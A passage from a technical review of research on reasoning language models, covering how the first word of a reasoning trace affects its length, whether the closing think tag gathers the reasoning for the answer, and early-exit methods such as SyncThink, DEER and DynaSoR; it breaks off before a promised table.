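Nguyen and colleagues attribute the effect to the distillation data, which mixed direct solutions from DeepSeek-V3 with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 that check and backtrack. If nothing in a question indicates which style should follow, a model may learn to rely on the first word. They did not test this by retraining the distilled models.

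Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested this on Olmo-3-7B, a model with public training data. In one stage of that data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of 10 billion tokens and repeated that stage of training on the edited sample. When its response started with "Chicken", the model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited sample. The model trained on the edited sample still scored 38.3% when its response started with "Okay", probably because it had learned the association at an earlier stage.

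The effect of the word also depended on its position in the reply. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%. Inserting it in the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to 23–30%, so "Okay" does not act as a general instruction to reason more.

Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B, the model from which DeepSeek built Llama-8B. Llama-8B responds strongly to its first word, so distillation probably created much of that sensitivity. However, one study measured accuracy and the other measured mostly length.

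### Changing one word and keeping the next 199 tokens

The Mid-Think results left open whether the first word affects length only by leading to different text. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only the first token with "To" or "First", and let the model continue. They also made the opposite change. For comparison, they averaged the original ending with two new continuations of the unedited text.

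One example problem is about a pet shop that sells goldfish to pay for a tank. After "Okay", Qwen-7B wrote another 659 tokens and rechecked its answer, 110, several times. When the researchers changed "Okay" to "First" and kept the next 199 tokens, three continuations were 224, 218 and 309 tokens long. The one continuation they published also reaches 110.

The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens after the first 200, with accuracy in brackets. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

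| Benchmark and model | "Okay" or "Alright" kept | Changed to "To" | "To" or "First" kept | Changed to "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 (88.6%) | 419 (86.3%) | 48 (74.1%) | 510 (75.4%) |
| GSM8K, Qwen-7B | 1,019 (94.8%) | 483 (93.7%) | 43 (82.8%) | 75 (83.0%) |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 1,348 (89.0%) | 683 (86.6%) | 47 (54.5%) | 235 (56.3%) |
| MATH-500, Qwen-1.5B | 3,343 (78.5%) | 1,968 (76.4%) | 266 (62.8%) | 2,260 (70.9%) |
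| MATH-500, Qwen-7B | 2,796 (88.6%) | 2,278 (88.2%) | 240 (71.3%) | 1,104 (79.9%) |
| MATH-500, Llama-8B | 3,101 (81.4%) | 2,368 (80.8%) | 278 (53.4%) | 1,992 (66.8%) |
| HumanEval, Qwen-1.5B | 3,426 (65.0%) | 3,186 (64.7%) | 2,457 (68.2%) | 3,022 (68.3%) |
| HumanEval, Qwen-7B | 2,587 (85.1%) | 2,453 (86.5%) | 1,690 (84.4%) | 2,373 (85.7%) |
| HumanEval, Llama-8B | 2,551 (83.5%) | 2,253 (82.6%) | 1,431 (76.5%) | 2,279 (83.3%) |

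Reasoning length moved in the expected direction in every row, so the first word still has an effect 200 tokens later that the text in between cannot explain. The slightly odd wording of the edited text ("First, so I need to figure out") probably doesn't explain the result, because a general disturbance to the model would be unlikely to shorten reasoning after one change and lengthen it after the opposite one, and accuracy held up well. Swapping "Okay" and "Alright" would have been a useful additional control.

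The two halves of the table cover different sets of questions, because many short traces end before 200 tokens. For Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, only 165 of the 500 questions had a short trace that reached 200 tokens, and those traces were nearly finished. MATH-500 is a better test of lengthening. On it, the added reasoning raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points, while shortening the long traces lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. The true loss from shortening may be larger, because Liu and colleagues stopped all reasoning at 8,192 tokens and counted unfinished replies as wrong, which lowers the measured accuracy of long reasoning more.

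The effect of changing the first word also depends on how much of the text after it is kept. On MATH-500, changing the first word to "To" cut Qwen-1.5B's remaining reasoning by 61% when the researchers kept the next 49 tokens, but by only 41% when they kept the next 199. Evidently, either the text in the style of "Okay" counteracts the new first word, or the word's influence fades with distance.

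Shortening had much less effect on code. Replacing a long opening with a short one cut the remaining reasoning by 5 to 13%, while the opposite change lengthened it by 23 to 59%. Even without a replacement, reasoning length differs less between the two kinds of opening on code. Qwen-7B's reasoning on HumanEval averaged 1,622 tokens after "First" and 2,797 after "Okay". On FOLIO, a set of logic questions, it averaged 283 and 926 tokens, and changing the first word cut the remaining reasoning by 15 to 42% across the three models.

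When the first word changes, the model recomputes the vectors at the next 199 positions even if the text there stays the same, and attention heads at those positions can pick up information about the new word. A later token could therefore be influenced by attending to the word itself or to any position that already carries information about it, and swapping the word cannot by itself distinguish these two routes.

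### Where the predictions diverge

To find out where the word has its influence, Liu and colleagues ran the model over the same reasoning twice, once with "First" as the first word and once with "Okay". At each position *t* they compared the two next-token distributions:

*J*<sub>t</sub> = JS(*p*<sub>t</sub><sup>First</sup>, *p*<sub>t</sub><sup>Okay</sup>),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. At most positions, *J*<sub>t</sub> was small. The 10% of positions with the highest values accounted for 69 to 82% of the total across the three models and two mathematics benchmarks. These sensitive positions were more common early in the reasoning, but some came much later.

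We would expect any change to the context to produce some of this concentration. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that models predict most tokens in their reasoning, such as the ends of words and parts of formulas, with near certainty, and that only a minority of tokens are uncertain. A different first word can do little to change the near-certain predictions.

A large divergence also doesn't have to concern length. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of the high-uncertainty tokens served to plan the solution, and most of the others only varied the phrasing or the calculation. Some of the sensitive positions may likewise be choices between words such as "So" and "Now", which would leave the length unchanged.

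The model also tended to attend more to the first word at sensitive positions. The rank correlation between *J*<sub>t</sub> and attention to the first word, calculated within each trace, was 0.32 to 0.40. Removing linear trends in position, in case both quantities decline as the text gets longer, left a correlation of 0.25 to 0.38. In the most sensitive tenth of positions, attention to the first word was on average at the 77th to 82nd percentile for that trace. The association is moderate and shows only that attention accompanies the effect.

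### Blocking attention at sensitive positions

Liu and colleagues next let the models write freely after "First" or "Okay". Whenever *J*<sub>t</sub> exceeded a threshold, they blocked attention to the first word in every layer and head for that step only. As a control, they blocked this attention at every third position regardless of sensitivity.

On the two mathematics benchmarks, blocking at sensitive positions closed 51 to 96% of the length gap between the two openings. It always closed more of the gap than the control, although it affected 0.6 to 23% of positions and the control affected 33%.

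On a GSM8K problem about the age of a boy's sister, Qwen-7B used 125 tokens when its reasoning began with "First" and 1,030 when it began with "Okay". In the longer trace, it tried several methods and confirmed the answer each time. With blocking, the traces took 178 and 168 tokens, and both continued with "let me break this down step by step". All four traces gave the right answer, 28.

The results for logic and code come with exact average lengths, from which the share of the gap closed can be calculated:

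| Benchmark and model | Length after "First" and "Okay" | Every third position | *J*<sub>t</sub> > 0.2 | *J*<sub>t</sub> > 0.1 | *J*<sub>t</sub> > 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, Qwen-1.5B | 291 and 1,679 | 15% | 42% | 51% | 67% |
| FOLIO, Qwen-7B | 283 and 926 | 27% | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| FOLIO, Llama-8B | 250 and 993 | 15% | 71% | 79% | 77% |
| HumanEval, Qwen-1.5B | 2,910 and 3,717 | 26% | 42% | 55% | 26% |
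| HumanEval, Qwen-7B | 1,622 and 2,797 | 39% | 15% | 30% | 37% |
| HumanEval, Llama-8B | 1,655 and 2,633 | 37% | 6% | 4% | 34% |

The results on FOLIO follow the same pattern as those on mathematics. On HumanEval, blocking every third position worked better than any threshold for two of the three models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the small gap on code leaves little room for improvement and that the thresholds select too few positions there. At the 0.2 threshold, blocking affected only 0.2 to 0.3% of positions in HumanEval traces that began with "Okay".

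The mathematics and logic results are good evidence that attention to the first word helps cause the difference in length, because the model wrote its own text and the word stayed in place. However, the control is imperfect because sensitive positions attend more to the first word, so blocking there removes more attention per position. Blocking attention to another early token at the same positions would have shown more clearly whether the effect depends on the first word specifically.

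The gap can narrow because short traces grow, even if long ones barely shrink. With the 0.2 threshold on FOLIO, Qwen-7B's traces grew from 283 to 680 tokens after "First" but shrank only from 926 to 910 after "Okay". On MATH-500, the change in Qwen-1.5B also came mainly from longer "First" traces. Traces that begin with "Okay" may stay long because they contain many other cues to continue. In Olmo-3-7B, Wang and colleagues found checking phrases in 97% of replies that began with "Okay" and in 5% of those that began with "To". Once such phrases are in the text, the model may continue reasoning without attending to "Okay".

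Part of the gap remained in every case. The model could still attend to the first word at positions below the threshold, and blocking attention to the word does not remove what other positions already encode about it.

### Exchanging predictions

In a second intervention, Liu and colleagues left attention alone and changed the predictions. At each sensitive position, they drew the next token from the distribution the model would have produced with the other first word. On the mathematics benchmarks, using predictions from "Okay" in traces that began with "First" made the reasoning 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. The reverse exchange shortened it by 53 to 90%. These were the average lengths on FOLIO:

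| Model and first word | No exchange | *J*<sub>t</sub> > 0.2 | *J*<sub>t</sub> > 0.1 | *J*<sub>t</sub> > 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, "Okay" | 1,679 | 541 | 397 | 324 |
| Qwen-1.5B, "First" | 291 | 691 | 905 | 1,098 |
| Qwen-7B, "Okay" | 926 | 381 | 322 | 305 |
| Qwen-7B, "First" | 283 | 567 | 648 | 743 |
| Llama-8B, "Okay" | 993 | 347 | 277 | 257 |
| Llama-8B, "First" | 250 | 572 | 705 | 808 |

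Replacing 4 to 5% of the predictions in the "Okay" traces removed more than 80% of the difference in length on FOLIO, so decisions at a small number of positions have a large effect on how long the reasoning runs. A change in this direction was expected, because exchanging the predictions at every position would have made the model write exactly as if it had begun with the other word. The experiment does not identify which of the exchanged positions matter. It also does not isolate the effect of attention, because the exchanged predictions reflect everything the other first word changed in the model.

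The exchange had a weaker effect on HumanEval. For Qwen-7B, using predictions from "Okay" raised the average length after "First" from 1,622 tokens to at most 2,425, while exchanging every third prediction raised it to 2,606.

### Use as a control

Blocking attention to the first word changes the length of freely generated reasoning, but it roughly doubles the computation per token. To decide whether a position is sensitive, the software must run the model a second time on the same text with the other first word. The method therefore saves computation only if it cuts the reasoning by more than half. Starting the reasoning with "To" or "First" requires no extra run.

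The threshold also gives poor control over reasoning length when attention is blocked. Lowering it blocks more positions, but this made almost no difference to length for Qwen-7B on FOLIO and had no consistent effect on HumanEval. When predictions were exchanged, length varied with the threshold in a more orderly way on FOLIO, but the same thresholds produced very different lengths in different models, and all the averages stayed between those of the two original openings. Liu and colleagues report accuracy after changing the first word, but not after blocking attention or exchanging predictions, so the effect of these intermediate lengths on accuracy is unknown. They also never increased attention to the first word, so the third of the four claims remains untested.

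All three models learned from DeepSeek-R1, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other model families may behave differently. Qwen3-8B is an obvious model to test next, since Yang and colleagues found that in Think mode its later tokens attend more to "Okay" than to any other token of the opening. The relevant word may differ in models with other training data, as it did in the model that had learned to begin with "We".

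## Whether the closing think tag gathers up the reasoning for the answer

An answer token can attend directly to the reasoning before it. It can also attend to the closing think tag, which comes at the end of the reasoning, has attended to it, and may hold a summary of it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ThinkLess* that models rely mainly on the tag. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SyncThink*, called the tag an information bottleneck and designed a method for ending the reasoning early. If they are right, much of a long trace is unnecessary, and software could insert the tag sooner with little harm to the answer.

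The two papers share three of their four authors. Both used Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-14B.

### Attention maps from one arithmetic problem

*ThinkLess* shows attention maps for several layers of Llama-8B on a single GSM8K problem. In the early layers, attention spreads evenly over the reasoning. In deeper layers, it concentrates on the boundary, especially the closing tag. Li and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask, which lets information move only forward and so should make it collect at the end. The mask explains how the tag could hold a summary, but the last few words of the reasoning can attend to almost as much of the text as the tag can.

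*SyncThink* also includes layer-by-layer maps for Llama-8B on one GSM8K problem, with an identical caption. The two figures are almost certainly the same, so they do not count as independent evidence. Both captions mention similar observations in other models and datasets but give no numbers for them.

The newer evidence in *SyncThink* is a map of layer 29 and a saliency analysis, again on one GSM8K example and apparently the same model. In the saliency analysis, the path from the reasoning to the answer through the closing tag dominated, and the direct path was negligible. Saliency peaked in layers 1 and 2, remained important in layers 5 to 15 and faded on all paths above layer 20.

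Saliency is better evidence than attention maps, and here it weakens the case based on them. Layer 29, where the maps show strong attention to the tag, is in the range where saliency has faded. This is consistent with the tag being an attention sink, and Li and colleagues call it a "Reasoning Attention Sink". A sink in the usual sense contributes little information, so the tag can't also be the main source of information for the answer unless it plays different roles in different layers.

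An attention map can also make one token look more important than it is. Suppose the tag gets 10% of an answer token's attention and each of 400 reasoning tokens gets 0.15%. The tag's column is the brightest in the map, but the reasoning tokens get 60% in total. Saliency curves have the same problem if they show averages per connection, and the description of the method doesn't specify whether they do.

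### Removing the reasoning altogether

In another test, Li and colleagues inserted a closing tag after every 16 tokens of Qwen-7B's reasoning. They compared the final-layer vectors at these tags by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Neighbouring tags had a similarity of about 0.9, and even early tags resembled the last one. Li and colleagues concluded that later reasoning adds little. However, the vectors might be similar whatever the reasoning contained, because they all belong to the same token and help predict what follows it, usually a blank line. Comparing tags from unrelated problems would have shown how much of the similarity comes from the token itself.

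They also cut the reasoning at different points on BBH, a set of difficult logic and symbol-manipulation tasks. Accuracy fell as the cut moved later, then recovered. They attribute the drop to badly formatted answers, such as a number where the task required an option letter, and report that accuracy rose substantially after they corrected the format by hand.

Their method inserts the closing tag right after the opening one and adds a short instruction about the answer format, so it skips the reasoning, much as NoThinking does. The table shows average accuracy and reply length in tokens across GSM8K, BBH, GPQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

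| Model | Full reasoning | Reasoning skipped | Skipped, with format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 62.3%, 2,189 | 58.8%, 382 | 62.9%, 394 |
| Llama-8B | 60.3%, 2,490 | 58.3%, 371 | 60.6%, 724 |
| Qwen-14B | 74.8%, 2,145 | 71.0%, 360 | 73.1%, 374 |

The full-reasoning baseline does not seem to have included the format instruction, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. There, skipping the reasoning lowered scores by 2 to 4 points.

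These results can't support the bottleneck claim, because a closing tag placed right after the opening tag has no reasoning to gather. Li and colleagues anticipate this objection and suggest that the tag has come to stand for reasoning the model does internally. With that addition, the claim fits good answers after either long reasoning or none, and it is hard to see which accuracy result would count against it.

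On GSM8K, Llama-8B scored 79.4% with full reasoning and 79.8% with none. If its answers hardly depended on the reasoning on this benchmark, the weak attention to the reasoning in the attention maps is poor evidence of what happens on harder problems.

### A stopping rule based on the tag's rank

SyncThink keeps the reasoning but tries to end it once the model has enough information. The software does the following each time the model is about to write a token:

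1. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by its probability of coming next and finds the rank of the closing tag. The most probable token has rank 0.
2. It computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model is certain.
3. It computes a threshold that rises with the number of steps so far and falls with entropy.
4. If the tag's rank is at or below the threshold, it inserts the tag and the model starts its answer.

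With *R*<sub>t</sub> for the tag's rank at step *t* and *p*<sub>t</sub> for the next-token distribution, the software stops the reasoning when

*R*<sub>t</sub> ≤ β(*t*) · exp(−λ*H*(*p*<sub>t</sub>)), where *H*(*p*<sub>t</sub>) = −Σ *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) log *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*).

Li and colleagues set β(*t*) = *t* and λ = 0.8, with an upper bound to keep the threshold from becoming too loose in long traces.

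Suppose the tag has rank 150 at step 300. If the model gives one token 80% probability and another 20%, the entropy is 0.50 and the threshold is 300 × e<sup>−0.40</sup> = 201, so the software inserts the tag. If the model gives eight tokens equal probability, the entropy is 2.08 and the threshold is 57, so the reasoning continues. At step 1,000, the same eight-way split gives a threshold of 189, so the software would insert the tag if its rank were still 150.

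The rank is a score for the next token and does not measure attention. While the software tracks the rank, the tag isn't in the text, so no token can attend to it. SyncThink could work equally well if the answer never attended to the tag, so its results are not evidence for the bottleneck.

The rank is also a doubtful sign that the model is ready to answer. In the trace that Li and colleagues describe, the tag fell below rank 10,000 at the start, recovered to about 1,000, fluctuated between 100 and 1,000 during most of the reasoning and reached the top only at the end. On BBH, accuracy levelled off after about 60% of the reasoning, but the median rank was still around 1,000, a delay they call "Cognitive Lag". The rank therefore barely reflects the point at which more reasoning stops helping, so when the model stops depends largely on the growing threshold. Since models predict most reasoning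 tokens with near certainty, the threshold is often close to *t*, and the rule may behave much like a loose token cap.

The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average number of generated tokens.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | GPQA | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, full reasoning | 87.57 | 61.15 | 65.86 | 30.30 | 61.22 | 2,141 |
| Qwen-7B, SyncThink | 87.49 | 59.10 | 63.03 | 38.38 | 62.00 | 671 |
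| Qwen-7B, no reasoning | 88.09 | 53.26 | 61.21 | 32.82 | 58.85 | 378 |
| Llama-8B, full reasoning | 78.47 | 62.80 | 73.33 | 24.24 | 59.71 | 2,499 |
| Llama-8B, SyncThink | 78.32 | 59.98 | 67.68 | 33.84 | 59.96 | 922 |
| Qwen-14B, full reasoning | 93.33 | 81.60 | 85.25 | 43.43 | 75.90 | 2,136 |
| Qwen-14B, SyncThink | 93.03 | 77.99 | 83.84 | 46.97 | 75.46 | 969 |

The abstract reports that SyncThink scored 62.00% with 656 tokens, against 61.22% with 2,141 for full reasoning. These results are for Qwen-7B alone, and SyncThink's token counts on the four benchmarks average 671, not 656. Time per question fell from 92 to 29 seconds. SyncThink also did better than keeping a fixed share of the reasoning. Keeping three-quarters gave 60.24% with 1,784 tokens, and keeping a quarter gave 54.88%, which is lower than with no reasoning at all.

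The gain over full reasoning comes entirely from GPQA. On the other three benchmarks, SyncThink scored lower than full reasoning with every model, by an average of 1.7 to 2.9 points. The GPQA baseline is unusually weak because the models could generate at most 8,192 tokens, and Qwen-7B's full replies to these questions averaged 5,444. Two other studies tested the same model on GPQA with random sampling. *Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) also used a limit of 8,192 tokens and reported 32.0%. *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) allowed 16,384 tokens and reported 49.0%. The limit probably explains most of that difference, so SyncThink's 38.38% seems to reflect a partial recovery of the accuracy lost to the limit. This makes it weaker evidence that long reasoning harms the answers.

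*SyncThink* does not compare its rule with a fixed token cap or with ThinkLess, which reached 62.9% on the same four benchmarks with Qwen-7B and no reasoning. Its account of λ is also inconsistent. According to the formula, a larger λ lowers the threshold and makes the reasoning longer, but the paper reports that raising λ made it shorter.

### Attention from the tag back to the reasoning

The closing tag can act as a bottleneck only if its position collects information from the reasoning. Choi and colleagues used the tag's attention to earlier tokens to decide which parts of the reasoning a model could do without. They worked with the key–value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Deleting a token's entry prevents later tokens from attending to it.

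After every 200 tokens (100 for Llama-8B), the software adds a short passage saying that time is up and the model should now summarise in one sentence, followed by a closing think tag. The model processes this passage but writes no summary. The software records how much the tag attends to each reasoning token, in each layer and head. It then splits the reasoning into steps at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "So", and gives each step *r* in each layer the average score

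*c*<sub>r</sub> = (1 / (*H*·|*r*|)) · Σ<sub>h</sub> Σ<sub>t∈r</sub> *A*<sup>h</sup><sub>tag,t</sub>,

where *H* is the number of heads, |*r*| the number of tokens in the step and *A*<sup>h</sup><sub>tag,t</sub> the attention weight from the tag to token *t* in head *h*. It deletes tokens from the lowest-scoring steps first. With a budget of 60 tokens, and 50 and 30 tokens in the two lowest steps, it would delete the whole of the first step and the 10 lowest-scoring tokens of the second. Finally, it removes the added passage and the model resumes its reasoning.

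Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4% for Qwen-7B and from 52.6% to 55.9% for Llama-8B. On GPQA, Qwen-7B improved from 32.0% to 36.4%. Qwen-7B's average cache on the mathematics benchmarks shrank by only 3%, so the main benefit was higher accuracy.

The largest gains are on small benchmarks, and some of these gains may not depend on the tag. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen-7B solved 7 without pruning, 10 with random pruning and 11 with pruning guided by the tag. On AIME 2024, the corresponding numbers were 11, 11 and 14. These runs also had the 8,192-token limit.

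On AMC 2023, the closing tag improved accuracy only when used with the summary instruction. When Choi and colleagues inserted the tag alone and ignored the division into steps, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 75.0% without pruning. Adding the summary instruction raised it to 77.5%, and scoring by steps raised it to 82.5%. On AIME 2024, however, the summary instruction alone lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 36.7%. Choi and colleagues attribute the weak results of the tag alone to inaccurate scores. A further control could have measured attention from another token in the summary instruction to test whether the tag is special.

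*FROST* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Phi-4-Reasoning, where a few reasoning steps account for much of the attention at the closing tag. Both findings fit the first half of the bottleneck claim, that the tag's position draws selectively on the reasoning, but neither study tests the second half, that the answer then relies on the tag.

### Answers that attend to the reasoning directly

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, measured the answer's attention on 100 examples from each of two datasets, using Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B. They summed the attention on each part of the text and averaged over all layers and heads. Answer tokens attended most to other answer tokens, second most to the reasoning, and very little to either think tag. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the tags mainly mark boundaries and do not store a summary.

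This evidence is much broader than a map of one problem, and it includes the same Llama-8B model. It doesn't quite refute the bottleneck, because an average over all heads could hide a few that attend strongly to the tag, just as a few heads in Qwen3 attend strongly to the empty think block. The published maps of individual heads show attention to the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not to the tags.

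The heads that attended most to the reasoning were mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of Llama-8B. As the model wrote its answer, their attention moved from the start of the reasoning towards the end, often stopping near a reflection word such as "wait". Sometimes attention followed several parallel tracks, apparently because the reasoning contained several solutions or checks. These heads may attend to the reasoning directly while deeper layers leave surplus attention on the closing think tag. If so, the maps in *ThinkLess* and the averages in *From Reasoning to Answer* could both be accurate.

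Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, found the same forward movement in the middle-to-late layers of Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, averaging over 100 correct GSM8K solutions for each model. They computed the centre of each answer token's attention,

*y*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *t*<sub>j</sub> *P̃*<sub>ij</sub>,

where *t*<sub>j</sub> is a position in the reasoning, scaled from 0 to 1, and *P̃*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of the token's attention to the reasoning that falls on that position. If three-quarters falls at 0.2 and one-quarter at 0.6, the centre is at 0.3. In correct solutions, the centre moved forward roughly in step with the answer. Human annotators saw the pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions from Llama-8B but in only 3 of 26 incorrect ones.

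One would expect an orderly path through the reasoning if the model uses it while writing out the solution, and such a path would be surprising if the tag already supplied everything. But Chen and colleagues rescaled the attention weights on the reasoning to add up to 1. The same path would appear whether the reasoning received 60% of the attention or 1%, so their result does not show how important direct attention to the reasoning is compared with the tag.

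Guo and colleagues scored each reasoning token by the total attention it received from all answer tokens. In one trace of more than 12,000 tokens, only 21.1% of the reasoning tokens scored above the average. They then had the model answer from just the question and the highest-scoring 30% of reasoning tokens. Accuracy was close to that with the full reasoning on six benchmarks, and much higher than with random or low-scoring tokens.

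This shows that a sparse selection of the text contains enough information for the answer. The model received the selected tokens as a new input and recomputed everything from them, so this isn't a knockout experiment. The selection may also have included the final result, which reasoning usually states near its end. The scores cover only the question and the reasoning, not the tag.

Guo and colleagues also trained a small network to predict these scores during generation, so that the software could delete low-scoring tokens from the cache. These are the average accuracies on the six benchmarks:

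| Older reasoning tokens kept | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All (full cache) | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| Highest predicted scores | 61.9% | 65.3% |
| Random selection | 42.2% | 61.9% |
| Lowest predicted scores | 39.8% | 57.6% |
| None | 59.6% | 63.5% |

In every row except the first, the cache also kept the question and the most recent 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. When the cache kept no older reasoning tokens, accuracy was only about 2 points lower than with the full cache, so most of what the model needed was in the question and the recent text. That fits with information moving towards the end of the reasoning, but the recent text contains many ordinary sentences as well as the closing tag. The deletions also affected the reasoning as well as the answer.

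Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Denoiser*, examined how reliable such attention scores are. They labelled the reasoning steps of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 and measured attention to them from the last token of the answer. Informative steps received an average of 0.0065, repetitive steps 0.0033 and irrelevant steps 0.0021. However, Fang and colleagues warn that scores on single examples vary with the length and structure of the trace.

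Their evidence for this warning is indirect. They removed low-scoring steps from the trace before passing it to a detector of false answers. They then measured the detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one. On the question-answering benchmark TruthfulQA, one detector scored 68.63% with the full trace, 80.51% after filtering by attention and 87.32% after filtering by a network trained on attention from many examples. Scores for the other three detectors followed the same order. This suggests that attention on a single trace is useful but noisy, and gives a reason to distrust conclusions from one GSM8K problem, whichever route they favour.

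In another test, Fang and colleagues grouped similar steps and kept only the earliest or the latest step in each group. Keeping the latest steps preserved more of the model's internal representation of the answer. Useful information therefore seems to build up during reasoning, at least partly because the model restates it in words. If a model restates its result just before the closing tag, the tag would not have to store it.

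### Knockouts that would decide the matter

*From Reasoning to Answer* contains the most relevant intervention so far. Zhang and colleagues gave the models pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon. They aligned the ends of the two reasoning traces and copied the residual stream at the token stating the answer from one run into the other. This moved the prediction by up to about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a full switch to the other answer. The effect faded in the middle layers, at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the final answer began to work.

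The result shows that the content of the reasoning influences the answer, but not whether it does so directly or through the closing tag. Two knockouts on the same finished reasoning would distinguish these routes. In the table, "boundary" means the closing tag and the blank line after it, which is included because it could hold a copy of whatever the tag has gathered.

| What answer tokens cannot attend to | If the tag is the main route | If the direct route is the main one |
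|---|---|---|
| The boundary | accuracy falls | accuracy hardly changes |
| The reasoning | accuracy hardly changes | accuracy falls |

In the second knockout, the boundary tokens would still attend to the reasoning, so they could pass on any information they had collected from it. If neither knockout reduced accuracy, either route would be enough by itself.

The test needs problems that the model rarely solves without reasoning, which rules out GSM8K for these models. It also needs a control that blocks other tokens that receive a similar share of attention, in case the tag is merely an attention sink. Another run could leave only the last sentence of the reasoning visible, to check whether the answer merely copies a result stated there.

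*ThinkLess*, *SyncThink* and the studies that found direct attention to the reasoning do not include these knockouts. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) comes closest. It identifies tokens through which much of the information reaching the answer seems to pass, then masks attention for 20% of the tokens while the model regenerates its text. Masking these high-flow tokens strongly affected the final answer, and a comparison with low-flow and random tokens confirmed their importance. High-flow tokens recur at intervals throughout the reasoning, so information seems to gather at many points. The closing tag could still be one of those points, because the comparison does not test the tag separately.

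## When an inserted closing think tag does not stop the reasoning

To end reasoning early, software usually inserts a closing think tag and lets the model answer. Koh and colleagues found that some models keep reasoning after the inserted tag, sometimes for thousands of tokens, and answer only after writing a closing tag of their own. The researchers suspected that these models attend too little to the inserted tag, so they increased that attention and measured what changed. This directly tests the third claim, that increasing attention to a token changes the mode.

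### Two ways to choose the stopping point

SyncThink uses the rank of the closing tag to determine when to stop reasoning. DEER and DynaSoR, the two methods in this study, instead prompt the model for a trial answer while it is still reasoning.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced DEER, which works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it produces the word "Wait".
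2. The software replaces that word with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. The software takes the probability of the most likely token at each of the answer's *n* positions and computes their geometric mean, *C* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> · *p*<sub>2</sub> · … · *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>.
4. If *C* is above 0.95, the software discards the trial answer and inserts the closing tag. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and the model resumes its reasoning.

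For example, a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 has a confidence of 0.956, so the reasoning ends. If the last probability is 0.85, the confidence is 0.938 and the reasoning continues. With Qwen3-14B, DEER cut replies to an average of 57% of their usual length on five benchmarks, and accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.7%.

DynaSoR looks for agreement between successive trial answers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, interrupted the model at fixed intervals, such as every 64 tokens, with the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the start of an answer. If *y*<sub>k</sub> is the answer to probe *k*, the agreement over the last *w* probes is

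*C*<sub>k</sub> = (number of the last *w* answers equal to *y*<sub>k</sub>) / *w*.

The software stops the reasoning once this share reaches a threshold. It ignores answers that contain "wait" or "hmm". Koh and colleagues probed the model every 256 tokens and stopped the reasoning after three identical answers in a row. They then inserted a closing tag and had the model write a full answer, as in DEER.

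Neither signal shows that the reasoning is complete. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that successive probes follow the same line of reasoning, so their agreement shows only that the answer has not changed. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also required them to write a closing tag after the answer. On MATH-500, this requirement alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence score alone. In Koh and colleagues' MATH-500 runs, the trial answer was wrong in 10% of DEER's early exits for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation and 25% for QwQ-32B.

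### A second closing tag

Koh and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, QwQ-32B and two DeepSeek distillations, R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-14B (called Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-14B in earlier sections). The benchmarks were MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024, GSM8K and GPQA, with 2,087 problems in total.

In one example, a model had to add up the proper divisors of 284 and then the proper divisors of the result. It normally used 2,116 tokens for reasoning and 371 for the answer. DEER inserted a closing think tag after 1,090 tokens, when the model had already found the correct answer. The model continued with "Wait a second, that's interesting", rechecked its arithmetic, wrote a second closing tag and then gave the solution. The text after the inserted tag took 760 tokens, 389 more than the usual answer, which offset 38% of the reasoning tokens that DEER had saved.

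DEER intervenes where the model has just produced "Wait". In several of the published examples, the model writes "Wait" again immediately after the inserted tag. The model apparently continues as if the tag were not there.

Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination and measure it by the share of replies with a second closing tag. The table shows this share, averaged over the five benchmarks, and the median length of the answering phase on MATH-500 with DEER.

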